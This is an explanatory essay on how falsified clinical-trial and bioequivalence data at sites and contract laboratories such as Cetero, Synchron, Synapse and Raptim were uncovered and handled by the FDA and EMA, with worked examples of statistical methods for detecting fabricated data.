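The FDA considered eight inspections a lot for a trial with 1,800 sites, although that is less than half of one percent. In *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), the inspector general of the US health department estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites between fiscal years 2000 and 2005. The inspector general had to estimate because the FDA had no complete list of trials or sites.

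The 1% figure somewhat understates coverage. Many trials never support an application, and inspectors favour sites with many patients, so they see more than 1% of the data behind approvals. But a doctor who invents 15 patients instead of 400 has little reason to expect an inspection.

Doctors who read about a trial seldom learn of serious problems that inspectors found. For *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Charles Seife searched FDA inspection documents for sites that had received the worst of the three classifications, then looked for articles about the trials. He identified 57 published trials, 22 of which had involved false information. Only three of the 78 resulting journal articles mentioned the violations, and Seife found no later corrections or retractions that did.

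The FDA had redacted the documents so heavily that Seife often could not tell which trial they concerned. His 57 trials are therefore the ones he could identify, not a representative sample. One bad site among hundreds may not have changed a trial's result, and some authors may never have heard of the inspection. Still, readers could not judge whether the bad site mattered. According to *A Catastrophic Failure* (2008), a post on the medical blog Health Care Renewal, Aventis never published the results of Study 3014, yet a review article in the New England Journal of Medicine cited the study.

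### What to do with the rest of the trial

When the FDA disqualifies an investigator, its rules require it to examine the applications that contain that person's data. It removes the unreliable data and assesses whether the rest is enough to support the approval. It usually is when only one site in a large trial falsified data. Kirkman-Campbell's patients made up 1.7% of Study 3014, and without them the trial would still have had nearly 24,000 patients.

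The agency can also have the results reanalysed with and without the site's data. If the conclusion holds both ways, it does not depend on that site. But this comparison cannot detect false data from other sites, and problems at the one site may still be a sign of poor monitoring throughout the trial.

The harm from false data also depends on the type of trial. In a trial meant to show that a drug works better than a placebo, invented patients who do equally well on both make the drug look less effective, so the sponsor has a reason to find them. In a safety study, patients who never took the drug make it look safer because they cannot suffer its side effects. Suppose that Ketek caused severe liver damage in one patient in 3,000. Among 12,000 patients who took it, there would be about a 2% chance of seeing no cases. If a third of the 12,000 were invented, the chance would rise to about 7%.

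The FDA should therefore reject a whole study when the cause of the false data probably affected other sites too. Every site in Study 3014 had the same payment system, late monitoring visits and retrospective memos, and every site the FDA inspected had major problems. The roughly 70 sites West wanted to inspect had enrolled more than 7,000 patients, at least 29% of the trial. Excluding only Kirkman-Campbell's data would not have been enough, and the FDA was right to conclude that it could not trust the study. It should then have gone back to the advisory committee, or asked Aventis for a new study, before approving the drug.

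## Falsified bioequivalence studies at contract laboratories

The Ketek trial would still have had nearly 24,000 patients without Kirkman-Campbell's, but a bioequivalence study usually has only a few dozen volunteers, one clinic and one laboratory. If the laboratory falsified its results, the applicant may have no other evidence that its generic matches the brand-name drug.

False data from one CRO can also affect many applicants, because a CRO sells the same service to all of them. In May 2010 FDA agents went to Cetero Research's laboratory in Houston to investigate a former employee's allegations. Staff brought out five years of data from some 1,400 drug trials, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. An agency that finds false data in five of a laboratory's studies has to decide what to do about the rest. It cannot clear them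 by reading the files, because the same laboratory wrote them.

| CRO | Year of action | Affected in the US | Affected in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetero, Houston | 2011 | About 100 drugs, 81 of them generics | 7 medicines taken off the market |
| GVK Biosciences, Hyderabad | 2015 | — | About 700 forms and strengths suspended |
| Semler, Bangalore | 2016 | At least 8 generics | 136 drugs |
| Panexcell, Mumbai | 2020 (EU), 2021 (US) | 100 to 200 generic applications, together with Synchron | Every medicine that relied on its studies |
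| Synchron, Ahmedabad | 2021 (US), 2022 (EU) | Counted with Panexcell | About 100 generics |
| Synapse, Pune | 2024 | 39 applications | Nearly 400 drugs |
| Raptim, Navi Mumbai | 2025 | No count in the FDA's notice | — |

*A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet, and now a $50m Lawsuit* (Brennan, 2018) reports the American figure for Semler, which comes from the company's own lawsuit. The Pink Sheet's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* gives the joint figure for Panexcell and Synchron. Yasinski's *Hundreds Of Drugs Remain On The Market After Fraudulent Trials* gives both Synapse figures and quotes an FDA email that counts pending applications as well as approved ones. For Europe, FDAnews' *EMA Suspends 136 Drugs Due to Flawed Bioequivalence Studies* covers Semler, and *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2022) covers Synchron.

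These counts measure different things. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* counts each strength of a tablet separately, so the roughly 1,000 forms and strengths under review contained only about 50 active ingredients. EMA let about 300 of these forms and strengths stay on the market because the companies had good data from other sources.

Six of the seven laboratories are in India, but the problem extends beyond India. Before the Cetero case, the FDA had doubted five years of data from two MDS Pharma Services sites in Quebec, which put 217 generic drugs in question, according to ProPublica's *Double Dose*.

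### Cetero's clean records

Cetero paid its Houston chemists by the number of runs they completed each day. A run is a batch of blood samples that the instrument analyzes together with control samples of known strength. If the controls give wrong readings, the chemist has to abort the run, document the failure and start again. That takes time, so at Cetero it also reduced the chemist's pay. Cashton Briscoe, who operated one of the instruments, had photographs showing that colleagues had swapped control samples between runs. He also knew of a hidden filing system for failed runs.

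Patrick Stone, the lead FDA agent, had inspected Cetero's laboratory many times. Other laboratories gave him heaps of paperwork about failed tests and adjustments, while Cetero's records were nearly free of errors. He told ProPublica that this should have made him suspicious earlier.

Cetero's lawyer said that six chemists had committed the fraud, that the company had fired them, and that nobody had shown any result to be wrong. This defence has some merit, because a chemist who hurries to finish more runs has no reason to favour the generic. The errors may therefore have made the results less precise without biasing them towards a pass. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre, said the agency's risk analysis had found a misleading result very unlikely.

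The FDA limited its remedy accordingly. Under an agreement in April 2012, applicants had to repeat tests conducted from April 2005 to February 2008, or reanalyse the stored blood if it was still usable. Tests from the next 18 months needed only an independent audit. The FDA accepted later tests as they stood, although its inspectors had found deficiencies that lasted into December 2010.

### Synchron's two groups of volunteers

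Synchron Research Services had been in business for over two decades, and earlier inspections had raised no similar concerns, when two FDA inspectors arrived in November 2019. In a study of 72 volunteers, they noticed that peak blood levels tended to be higher on the generic in the first half of the group and higher on the brand-name drug in the second half. They asked Synchron to analyse the two halves separately. These are the results, from the letter that the FDA later sent the company:

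| Volunteers | Peak ratio (90% interval) | AUC ratio (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–41 | 1.356 (1.155–1.590) | 1.230 (1.101–1.374) | Fail |
| 42–72 | 0.735 (0.605–0.894) | 0.752 (0.633–0.894) | Fail |
| All 72 | 1.035 (0.903–1.186) | 0.990 (0.889–1.103) | Pass |

To pass, the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the generic to the reference drug has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The generic's peak concentration was about a third higher than the reference's in the first group and about a quarter lower in the second, so the two drugs look equivalent when the groups are combined.

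This happens because the analysis averages logarithms. The natural log of 1.3555 is 0.304 and the log of 0.7354 is −0.307. Weighted by the number of volunteers in each group, the average is

(41 × 0.304 + 31 × −0.307) / 72 = (12.46 − 9.52) / 72 = 0.041

which converts back to a ratio of 1.042. Synchron's figure of 1.035 is slightly different, presumably because the full analysis also adjusts for the order of treatment. The two logs are almost the same size with opposite signs, so they nearly cancel. The same sum for AUC gives 0.995.

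If the last 31 volunteers had resembled the first 41, the study would have failed badly. With an interval as wide as the real one, the second group had to average about 0.82 or less for the whole study to pass.

The split is unlikely to be due to chance. Judging from the widths of the two intervals, genuine samples from one population would differ this much in about one study in 10,000. The true probability is higher because the inspectors saw the data before choosing where to divide the group, but it would stay below 1% even if they had tried all 71 possible dividing lines. The FDA reviews so many studies that it will occasionally see a one-in-a-hundred result from an honest laboratory, so the split alone would not have proved much.

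### The matching pairs and the notebook

The inspectors then looked at the blood-level curves of individual volunteers and found 16 nearly identical pairs, each with one volunteer from the first group and one from the second. The FDA took this as a sign that someone had substituted one person's samples for another's. WHO's inspectors had found something similar in 2004 at Vimta, Ranbaxy's contractor.

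Substitution could also explain why the ratio flipped. If a volunteer in the first group took the generic first and reached a peak of 136, then took the brand and reached 100, the ratio would be 1.36. If someone put that blood in the tubes of a volunteer in the second group who took the products in the opposite order, the 136 would count as the brand's peak and the 100 as the generic's, giving a ratio of 0.74. The second group's actual ratio was 0.735. This is only a possible explanation, and it is incomplete because the 16 pairs cover about half of the second group, some of the paired volunteers had taken the products in the same order, and the AUC ratios fit less well.

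Among loose papers at the laboratory, the inspectors found a notebook page that listed volunteer numbers in pairs. The list matched 14 of the 16 pairs. Somebody had written "B.F." after the last pair. Synchron said this probably meant batch failure, and the run with those two volunteers was the only batch failure reported for the study.

Synchron's reply, in April 2021, acknowledged the patterns but said that an internal investigation had found no errors. It made several arguments, and the FDA answered each of them:

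| Synchron's explanation | The FDA's answer |
|---|---|
| Blood levels of this drug vary a lot within one person | Such variation would appear throughout the study, not by group, and would make identical pairs less likely |
| The concentrations in each pair differ significantly | Most differ by less than Synchron itself allows when it tests one sample twice |
| Four other Synchron studies have the same split, so it must be normal | This suggests a problem throughout the company; other laboratories' studies of the same drugs show no such split |
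| The freezer custodian used the notebook to track pre-dose samples that needed repeat tests | 66 volunteers needed repeats and the page lists 28; for 13 of those, the custodian never took the samples out |

The last answer is the most damaging because it relies on Synchron's own freezer records. Variability might have seemed a reasonable explanation if the inspectors had found only the split, but it cannot account for a handwritten list of the matching pairs.

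The FDA agreed that the study's records were complete but objected that complete records could not explain the results. Synchron also told the agency that it had retrained its staff and removed spiral notebooks from the analytical department. These are good record-keeping practices, but they also make the next inspector less likely to find such a page.

In September 2021 the FDA rejected all the data that Synchron and Panexcell had ever submitted. Tampal, an official in the agency's generics office, calls this a precedent in the presentation *Impact Assessment of FDA's Data Integrity Notifications to Sponsors* (2023). In earlier cases the agency had rejected data from a particular period, as with Cetero, and had relied mainly on inspections. This time the main evidence came from reviewers' analysis of the data, and at one of the two laboratories the inspectors had not even issued a Form 483.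 The change was perhaps less abrupt than Tampal suggests, since the agency's 2016 notice about Semler had set no time limit either.

A blanket rejection is harsh on applicants whose studies were honest. But the FDA had found its evidence in a minority of Synchron's studies, and the company could neither explain what had happened nor show how far the problem extended. Rejecting only the studies from a certain period would have made sense only if someone knew when the fraud began and ended.

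### Synapse and the fourth group

Synapse's data had similar patterns. In a study of an iron product, volunteers took it in four groups, a few days apart. According to the FDA's letter to the company, the AUC ratios for the first three groups were 1.18, 1.36 and 1.22, and together those groups failed. The fourth group's ratio was 0.83, and the study passed when that group was included.

In another study, Synapse tested into compliance by replacing valid results that would have failed with results from repeat tests. The company blamed a processing error, but the FDA questioned why the error had affected only the samples at the peak, and why, in one run, it had spoiled one volunteer's samples but not another's processed alongside them.

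Synapse also defended one study with statistics, recalculating it in five ways, mostly by leaving out volunteers with suspicious data. The study passed in four of them, but in the fifth, which split the volunteers into two groups, one group failed on peak level. Synapse argued that nobody had needed to cheat. The FDA was right to reject this argument. An applicant cannot rescue a study by deleting the data that look false, because the same people may have changed other data too. Synapse also claimed that one pair of matching curves differed by 183% at the last time point, but both readings there were too low for its method to measure reliably. The two curves were within 20% of each other at 13 of the 15 time points with reliable readings.

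### Raptim and the audit that found nothing

The Raptim case involved tests on skin instead of blood. For some creams and gels, a laboratory can measure how fast the drug passes through pieces of donated human skin. Raptim cut each donor's skin into 20 pieces and recorded a separate curve for each piece. In a letter to the company, the FDA (2025) described two such studies, done about a month apart for different sponsors. Pieces of skin from eight donors in one study gave nearly the same curves as pieces from eight donors in the other. Two other studies, also for different sponsors, showed the same problem.

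Raptim argued that carefully controlled tests naturally give similar curves, but the published research it cited concerned averages of many curves, which are much more alike than single curves. Raptim's own data also contradicted the argument, because pieces of skin from one donor gave widely different curves. It would therefore be strange for pieces from two different people to match.

The laboratory and the FDA could have found the matches, but neither sponsor could have found them in its own data. The FDA now uses software to look for such matches.

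Raptim hired an outside firm to audit its studies, and the auditors reported "no evidence of sample reuse and reanalysis". The FDA replied that it would not expect a laboratory's records to document how staff had falsified data. If a technician tests the same skin twice and records it under two names, an auditor who compares the report with the paperwork will find that they agree.

Other laboratories had also offered clean audits in their defence. An independent audit cleared Semler in January 2016, three months before the FDA rejected its studies, and Synapse said sponsors and independent monitors had reported nothing critical. After the action against Panexcell and Synchron, applicants told the FDA their own investigations had found no problems. Tampal says the agency has no confidence in such conclusions because it had already found anomalies in its analyses of the same applications.

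The FDA has become much stricter since 2012, when it was willing to accept some of Cetero's tests based on an audit. The stricter position seems right for deliberate fraud. Auditors can find sloppy procedures, and they could compare curves across studies if they had the data. But Raptim was paying its auditors, and they did not explain the matches even though they knew exactly what the FDA suspected.

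The FDA rejected all of Raptim's laboratory studies on skin and other materials, but decided to consider its studies in human volunteers case by case. Inspectors had criticised the human studies too, because Raptim had discarded valid runs after repeating them, but the agency had not concluded that those studies were false.

### What the stored blood can show

Applicants often propose sending the stored blood to another laboratory, which is cheaper than running a new study. After the Panexcell and Synchron decisions, the FDA refused this because it could not trust the samples. If somebody has put volunteer 10's blood in volunteer 50's tube, a second laboratory will measure it correctly and reproduce the false result. This may be why Synchron gained nothing by pointing to samples it had reanalysed at the request of a WHO inspector.

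Reanalysing stored plasma can reveal fraud that took place after the blood was drawn, during laboratory analysis. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* (2025), in the AAPS Journal, describes how the FDA reanalysed samples from a study of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner. FDA staff suspected that the contract research organisation (CRO) had substituted or manipulated samples from the later volunteers to save a failing study. FDA investigators collected 2,392 plasma samples from the CRO's clinic, and the agency's laboratory measured the drug in them again using a method it had developed itself.

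The comparison suggested that chemists had manipulated results by changing the volume of plasma they tested. The reported concentration is the amount of drug the instrument measures divided by the volume the chemist was supposed to use. Suppose the procedure calls for 100 microlitres of plasma and the sample contains 300 nanograms of drug per millilitre. The instrument should measure 30 nanograms. If the chemist uses only 80 microlitres, it measures 24, and the reported concentration falls to 240 nanograms per millilitre. Doing this only to the generic's peak samples would lower a failing peak ratio of 1.30 to 1.04. The aim in the rivaroxaban study was probably to lower the peak ratio this way.

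The chemist's electronic files would look normal because the instrument did measure 24 nanograms, but the rest of the plasma would still be in the freezer at its true concentration. The article cautiously infers its conclusion from the differences between two sets of measurements. Those differences are still much stronger evidence than an odd pattern in the results alone. Finding them depended on the FDA collecting the tubes itself, before anyone had altered or discarded the leftover plasma.

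A successful reanalysis does not make the applicants' proposal safe, because reanalysis can expose a false study more easily than it can clear one. If the second laboratory gets different results, somebody has probably tampered with the first analysis, but it could get the same results either because the study was honest or because the tubes hold the wrong person's blood.

### New studies, BX ratings and suspensions

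When the FDA rejects a laboratory's studies, applicants have to repeat them elsewhere if approval depends on them. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), about Synapse, gave companies with approved generics 30 days to choose between a new study, due within a year, and withdrawing the product. The new laboratory must have no known, unresolved data integrity problems.

Meanwhile the FDA changes the generic's rating to BX, as it did with Bolar's version of Dyazide in 1989. The drug is still approved and doctors can still prescribe it, but the FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists substitute it automatically for the brand. A generic makes most of its sales through such substitution, so the rating puts pressure on the company without taking the drug off the market. Some companies asked to keep their old rating while they repeated the study, or warned that a BX rating would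 cause a shortage because of their large market share. The FDA refused and said it had to treat every application the same way.

The European Union goes further and suspends the medicines. Companies can get a suspension lifted by supplying good data from another source. In the Synapse case, national authorities could postpone a suspension for up to two years if patients had no alternative, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024). EMA's *Panexcell Clinical Laboratories* reports that none of the medicines in that case had adequate data from elsewhere.

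EMA also suspends medicines when the falsified records are only indirectly related to the result. At GVK, staff had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms for at least five years. False electrocardiograms do not alter blood-level ratios, but EMA argued that so many employees had taken part for so long that it could not trust the rest of their work.

Neither approach works quickly if companies stall. By spring 2013, nearly three years after the visit to Cetero, the FDA had received new data on 53 drugs and finished reviewing 21 of them. According to the Pink Sheet's *After Ignoring Letters From US FDA, Teva And Cipla Will Have ANDAs*, the agency took six years to move against two generics whose owners had never replaced their Cetero studies.

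### No safety signal, and no list of drugs

In 2023 Tampal reported on the effects of the Panexcell and Synchron decisions. The FDA had identified no shortages, no significant safety signals and no signs that the drugs had failed to work. Many of the generics had lost market share, and companies had withdrawn a substantial number of them.

The finding on shortages is convincing, but it applies to the American policy of leaving the drugs on sale. Europe took Synapse's drugs off the market, and The Swiss Times' *Drug shortages* (2024) predicted that this would worsen existing shortages of generics.

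The finding on safety is weaker because patients who take a weak pill may never know it, as in the Ranbaxy case. Tampal also says that companies withdrew products either for business reasons or because the products were not bioequivalent. So at least some of these generics did differ from the brand, and the FDA's monitoring had missed this.

Critics want the agency to do more. Suzanne Robotti, a member of one of the FDA's advisory committees, told Yasinski that affected generics should come off the market until someone confirms that they are safe and effective. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, made the more modest request in the Cetero case that the agency publish its reviews, saying that "otherwise it's just a black box."

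The FDA says it cannot legally reveal which applicant used which CRO because that is confidential commercial information. Woodcock also argued in 2013 that publicity would have led to "misunderstanding and inappropriate actions", such as patients giving up a medicine they needed. That danger is real, and suddenly withdrawing the drugs would be worse for most patients than a small uncertainty about dose. Withdrawal is easier to justify for drugs such as blood thinners and epilepsy medicines, where a modest difference in dose can matter, if other companies can supply them.

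The case for secrecy is much weaker than the case against withdrawal. EMA publishes lists of the medicines it suspends, and it explained why it kept others on the market. The FDA itself discloses some of this information in its public database, where patients can look up whether their generic has a BX rating. Yasinski found eight BX entries among nearly 187 for atorvastatin, the generic form of Lipitor. But the database doesn't include the reason for a rating, and many drugs are rated BX for unrelated reasons. Brand-name drugs don't get these ratings, so nobody outside the FDA and the companies can tell which four brand-name applications relied on Synapse.

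Secrecy also keeps doubtful data in circulation. Cetero had run the key test for an injectable form of Temodar, a brain cancer drug. In 2013 the drug's label still carried the results, and so did a journal article whose editor had never heard of the problem. Max Schwarz, an oncologist whose patients had given blood for the study, learned of the problem from a reporter. He still had confidence in the drug but thought the FDA should have told the doctors involved. If the law really prevents such disclosure, Congress should change it. An applicant's interest in hiding its contractor's name seems slight once the FDA has concluded that the contractor falsified data.

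### Semler's lawsuit

During a surprise inspection in autumn 2015, inspectors found a spreadsheet on a server at Semler, a contract research organization (CRO). The following April, FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2016) announced that Semler had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples and that sponsors would have to repeat its studies. Such a blanket rejection can destroy a CRO, and Semler sought compensation from the FDA.

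In January 2018 Semler sued for $50 million. Brennan reports that the company accepted that the spreadsheet contained fabricated data, but said a rogue employee had planted it while colleagues were at lunch. The employee was supposedly working with former Semler staff who had joined a competing CRO in Bangalore. Semler added that European regulators and WHO had simply followed the FDA.

WHO, at least, had its own evidence. According to GaBI Online's *EMA halts sales of unreliable generics*, it had inspected Semler and found instructions for manipulating samples on the company's servers. A saboteur could have planted those too, but each additional file makes that explanation less plausible.

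The FDA was still asking the court to dismiss the case in May 2019, according to Law360's *Semler Research Center Private Limited v. United States Food and Drug Administration*. The Pink Sheet's *CRO Does Not Have Same Rights As Sponsor, Court Says In Tossing* reported that the court eventually did so, holding that requiring new studies had not violated Semler's right to due process and that the government was immune from claims that it had interfered with Semler's business. The court could reach both conclusions without deciding who had made the spreadsheet.

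The ruling leaves CROs in a weak position. An applicant can ask for a hearing before the FDA withdraws a drug's approval, but a laboratory whose entire output the agency has called unreliable has no comparable right, even though it may lose all its customers. The FDA does now hear the laboratory's side before rejecting its data. Synchron, Synapse and Raptim each got a detailed letter and a chance to explain their data, and Raptim also got a meeting. Adding an independent scientific review of the disputed data would be fair, and it need not delay the FDA's warning to applicants.

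Destroying a CRO also does less to stop the fraud than one might expect. Cetero went bankrupt in 2012, re-emerged under a new name and went bankrupt again within a year. More than 1,000 people lost their jobs, most of whom had nothing to do with the Houston chemists. After the Raptim notice, bioequivalence specialists discussed the case in an online thread, *Ooops ! They did it again* (Ohlbe, 2025). One of them, Helmut from Vienna, predicted that such cases would continue for as long as cheap CROs were worth the risk to sponsors. He wrote that the sponsor repeats the study elsewhere and the guilty laboratory closes, while its staff move to the next one, "knowing now what to avoid".

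## Statistical detection of fabricated trial data

Synchron's study passed as a whole, but its two groups of volunteers gave opposite results, and anyone with the concentration data could have seen this without visiting the laboratory. Statistical screening means searching for such patterns, which real patients and instruments rarely produce. It costs far less than an inspection and can cover every site in a trial. But genuine data contain odd patterns too, so analysts need to know how often those patterns arise by chance.

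### Why invented data look wrong

Someone who invents blood pressures usually knows what a typical one looks like. It is much harder to invent 200 that vary as much as real ones and fit each patient's age, weight and earlier readings. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs to look for the resulting flaws and tried them on three trials, one of which contained planted errors and fake patients. These are the usual signs, along with innocent explanations for them:

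| Sign | How fraud produces it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variation | The inventor avoids extreme values, or splits one blood sample among several patients | The site treats an unusually uniform group |
| Favoured final digits | People have favourite numbers | Nurses round blood pressures to the nearest 5 or 10 |
| Missing correlations | The inventor makes up each column separately | The relationship is weaker in these patients |
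| Implausible dates | The inventor forgets to check for Sundays and holidays | The clinic opens at weekends |
| Copied rows | Copying a real patient is quicker than inventing one | Someone pasted a block of data twice |

To test for too little variation, a statistician can divide the variance at one site by the variance at all the others:

F = s²(site) / s²(others)

If the standard deviation of blood pressure is 8 among 30 patients at one site and 16 among thousands of patients elsewhere, the ratio of the variances, F, is 64/256, or 0.25. Chance would produce a value that low at far fewer than one in 1,000 sites with genuine data.

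Missing correlations are easiest to see in combinations of values. In their review of such methods, Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, describe the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a patient's combination of values is. For two measurements it is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the patient's distances from the two averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the measurements. Take height and weight, with an assumed correlation of 0.7. A patient 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 2.6, which is unremarkable. A patient equally far above average in height and below average in weight has a D² of 15.0, which only about one real patient in 1,800 would reach if the measurements follow a normal distribution. Neither the height nor the weight would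 look odd on its own.

### A test of final digits

Take an invented site that reports 60 haemoglobin readings in whole grams per litre, such as 137. Real readings spread over several tens of units, so the final digit should be close to random, and each digit should appear about six times. These are the site's counts:

| Final digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
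| Observed | 2 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Expected | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (Observed − expected)² | 16 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 49 | 1 | 16 |

The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 118 / 6 = 19.7

The ten digit counts have nine degrees of freedom, because the last count follows from the other nine. Random digits give a chi-square above 16.9 in 5% of cases and above 19.7 in about 2%. The site has too many 3s and 7s, which people often pick when they want a number to look random. But in a trial with 100 honest sites, about two would have a chi-square this high by chance.

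The comparison with equal counts also suits only some measurements. Body temperatures vary too little for it, and an instrument may produce some digits more often than others. Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, addressed this by using colleagues as a control. They examined several hundred radiation and cell biology experiments and compared one researcher's figures with those of nine other members of the same laboratory and of three outside laboratories. They tested final digits and also looked for odd patterns in sets of three repeated colony counts, because someone who starts from a desired average may write it down and then add one number on either side. The patterns in the researcher's data were very unlikely to arise by chance, often with probabilities well below 0.001.

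A related test uses Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers in many natural data sets begin with a 1. The law suits quantities that range over several powers of ten. Genuine systolic blood pressures depart from it because nearly all of them begin with a 1, so Fronc and colleagues' claim that clinical data that depart from the law imply fraud is much too strong.

### Comparing each site with the rest

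In central statistical monitoring, the sponsor's statisticians compare each site with all the others while the trial is still running. They don't have to decide in advance what normal data look like, but they have to interpret many more results. In the example below, the software ran 838 tests on each of 60 sites. At the usual 5% threshold, about 2,500 of those 50,280 tests would look significant even if every site were honest.

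One solution is to combine a site's results into a single score. Fronc and colleagues give a simplified formula, a weighted geometric mean of the site's p-values:

mean = exp( Σ wⱼ ln pⱼ / Σ wⱼ )

Here pⱼ is the probability that an honest site would differ from the others at least this much on test j. The weight wⱼ reduces the influence of tests that largely repeat one another. If a site has three equally weighted p-values of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.50, their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.001, or 0.10. If the tests are independent, an honest site gets a mean that low about 3.2% of the time. The software converts this probability to a score, −log₁₀(0.032) = 1.5, and flags any site above 1.3, which corresponds to 5%.

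de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried this on a European stroke prevention trial from the early 1990s with 7,040 patients. One of its 60 sites had enrolled 438 people, most of them real stroke patients who never received the trial drugs. The analysts did not know which site it was or what had happened there.

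The software flagged five sites and ranked the fraudulent one second. That site's blood pressures and laboratory results varied too little, and it had reported no minor side effects. An earlier investigation had found that its blood samples were all mixtures taken from a few people. The top-ranked site was apparently honest but had older and sicker patients. The other three flagged sites would have deserved a closer look, but the article does not report fraud at any of them.

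The researchers repeated the analysis with progressively less data. They could still detect the fraudulent site using only the data it had produced by May 1991, a quarter of its final total. The trial's own team became suspicious enough to order a detailed analysis in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. A year's warning would have been valuable. However, the analysts used cleaned data, and several worked for the company that sells the software.

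Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues (2013), in *Central statistical monitoring*, studied POISE, a cardiovascular trial in which investigators had documented fabricated data at 9 of 109 sites. The researchers started with 52 possible warning signs and built five risk scores, each combining three signs worth up to four points apiece. A total of seven or more counts as high risk. A randomly chosen fraudulent site scores higher than a randomly chosen honest site 90% to 95% of the time.

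That result is impressive, but the researchers had very few fraudulent sites, only nine, to help them choose among 52 signs, and a score usually performs best on the data used to build it. They also tested the scores on a second trial, where high scores were rare. Because that trial had no fabricated data, the test could show only that false alarms are rare, not whether the scores detect fabrication.

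Comparing sites also fails if too many of them share a fault. De Viron and colleagues warn that the method may lose sensitivity once more than 20% of the data are contaminated. In the Ketek study, where all eight sites the FDA inspected had major problems, a bad site might have looked average.

### How many flagged sites are honest

Fraud is rare enough that even a good test flags mostly honest sites. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* cites an estimate that about 2% of researchers have been involved in misconduct. Suppose that 2% of sites fabricate data, and that a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. The false alarm rate in the stroke trial was similar, if the four other flagged sites were honest. Among 1,000 sites, the numbers are:

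| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 flagged sites, 49 (73%) are honest. If only one site in 500 is fraudulent, about 97% of flagged sites are honest. In POISE, where 8% of sites had fabricated data, most of the same test's flags would have been correct. A flag is therefore more reliable where fraud is more common, and a sponsor that already has a tip about a site can trust a flag more.

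A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 16 fraudulent sites and about two honest ones. But tests on the same data are seldom independent. The top-ranked site in the stroke trial had older patients, which affected its laboratory results, side effects and neurological examinations. A different kind of evidence, such as a patient's hospital chart, is a better second test.

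CluePoints, the company behind the stroke trial analysis, reported nearly 30,000 signals on continuous measurements across 786 studies, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Detecting fraud in clinical trials using statistical data monitoring*. Reviewers judged 32% of the signals to be real issues, including sloppiness as well as fraud.

### Finding copied blood-level curves

Bioequivalence studies usually have only one site, so they need tests that don't rely on comparing sites. *Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (Fuglsang, 2021) describes two sets of programs that regulators had already used extensively to catch laboratories swapping or diluting samples partway through a failing study.

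The Buster programs look for a change partway through the study. They add volunteers one at a time and recalculate the confidence interval after each. In an honest study the average ratio tends to settle, while in a manipulated one it may move towards failure and then reverse. Buster can also count runs, or sequences of consecutive volunteers whose results fall on the same side of the expected value. If ten results are above it and ten below, a random order gives 11 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. As few as six runs would be unusual, with a probability of roughly 1% to 2%.

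The SaToWIB programs compare each volunteer's curve with everyone else's and rank the pairs by similarity. Helmut Schütz, a bioequivalence specialist in Vienna, does something similar in his own program, according to Schütz (2024), in *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence*. He uses a similarity factor that specialists know from comparing how tablets dissolve:

f₂ = 50 × log₁₀( 100 / √(1 + mean squared difference) )

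With concentrations on a percentage scale, identical curves score 100, curves that differ by 2 points throughout score 83, and curves that differ by 10 points score 50.

It is hard to decide which scores are suspicious because even a small study contains many pairs of volunteers. Synchron's study had 72 volunteers, which makes 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs. If one in 1,000 pairs of honest volunteers matched closely by chance, an honest study of this size would contain 2.6 matches on average, and about 92% of such studies would contain at least one. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% for the whole study, a reviewer would have to flag only matches so close that they occur by chance in about one pair in 51,000. Each volunteer also has two curves, one for each drug, and comparing all the curves between volunteers makes four times as many pairs.

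A single match is therefore weak evidence. The 16 matches at Synchron would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance if the one-in-1,000 figure were right, but nobody knows the right figure for a given drug. Some drugs produce similar curves in most people, and others produce very different ones. Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024) note in *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR) as a Tool* that no formal test for duplicate curves exists, although companies have lost hundreds of marketing authorisations because of them. They examined whether reanalysing a volunteer's samples could help, which seems promising because two analyses of the same blood show how alike true duplicates should be.

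The FDA's program, DABERS (Data Anomalies in BioEquivalence R Shiny), has the same limitation. In a passage that Schütz reproduces, the agency called the program effective but acknowledged that it had "no practical guidelines" on how similar two people's curves may be, and said it planned to try machine learning. Schütz adds that the runs test often misses manipulation, and that groups of volunteers can differ by chance. *Bust the Buster*, a post on a specialist forum, describes how someone tried to reproduce Fuglsang's method on data they had manipulated. The drift was visible but not statistically significant, and the ratios had started to rise by chance before the manipulation began.

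### How FDA reviewers follow up an anomaly

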